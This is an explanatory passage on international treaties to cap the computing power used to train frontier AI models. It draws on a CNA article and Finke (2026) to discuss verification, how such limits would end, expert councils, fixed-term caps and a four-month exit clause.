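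A ban in one country would leave developers elsewhere free to continue, so many proposals depend on a treaty. An expert cited in CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) thinks a slowdown might be harder for companies and countries to agree on than nuclear weapons limits were for Cold War governments. One likely reason is that inspectors can count missiles more easily than they can tell what a data center is computing.

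In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) considers a treaty between China and the members of NATO that caps the computing power used to train a model. Such a cap wouldn't stop progress completely, because better data and algorithms would still improve the models. He concentrates on how the limits would end, and found that none of the treaties he examined on nuclear weapons, biological weapons and the environment stated what would have to be achieved for the whole treaty to end.

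Members could ask a council of AI safety experts to decide when to relax the cap. Finke sees a problem with this, because countries might disagree with the council's decision even if the experts agreed on the risks. One country might care more about unemployment than the council did, and another might accept a higher risk of catastrophe. Governments that foresaw these disagreements would be less willing to sign.

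He recommends keeping the limits for a fixed period instead. A new organization would start work when the period began and specify what had to be true before development could safely go further. Members could leave early with four months' notice in extraordinary circumstances, such as a country outside the treaty catching up with them. He chose four months because the fastest construction of a frontier data center took about that long. The short notice would keep members from falling behind an outsider, but it would also let any member that claimed an emergency restart the race within four months.
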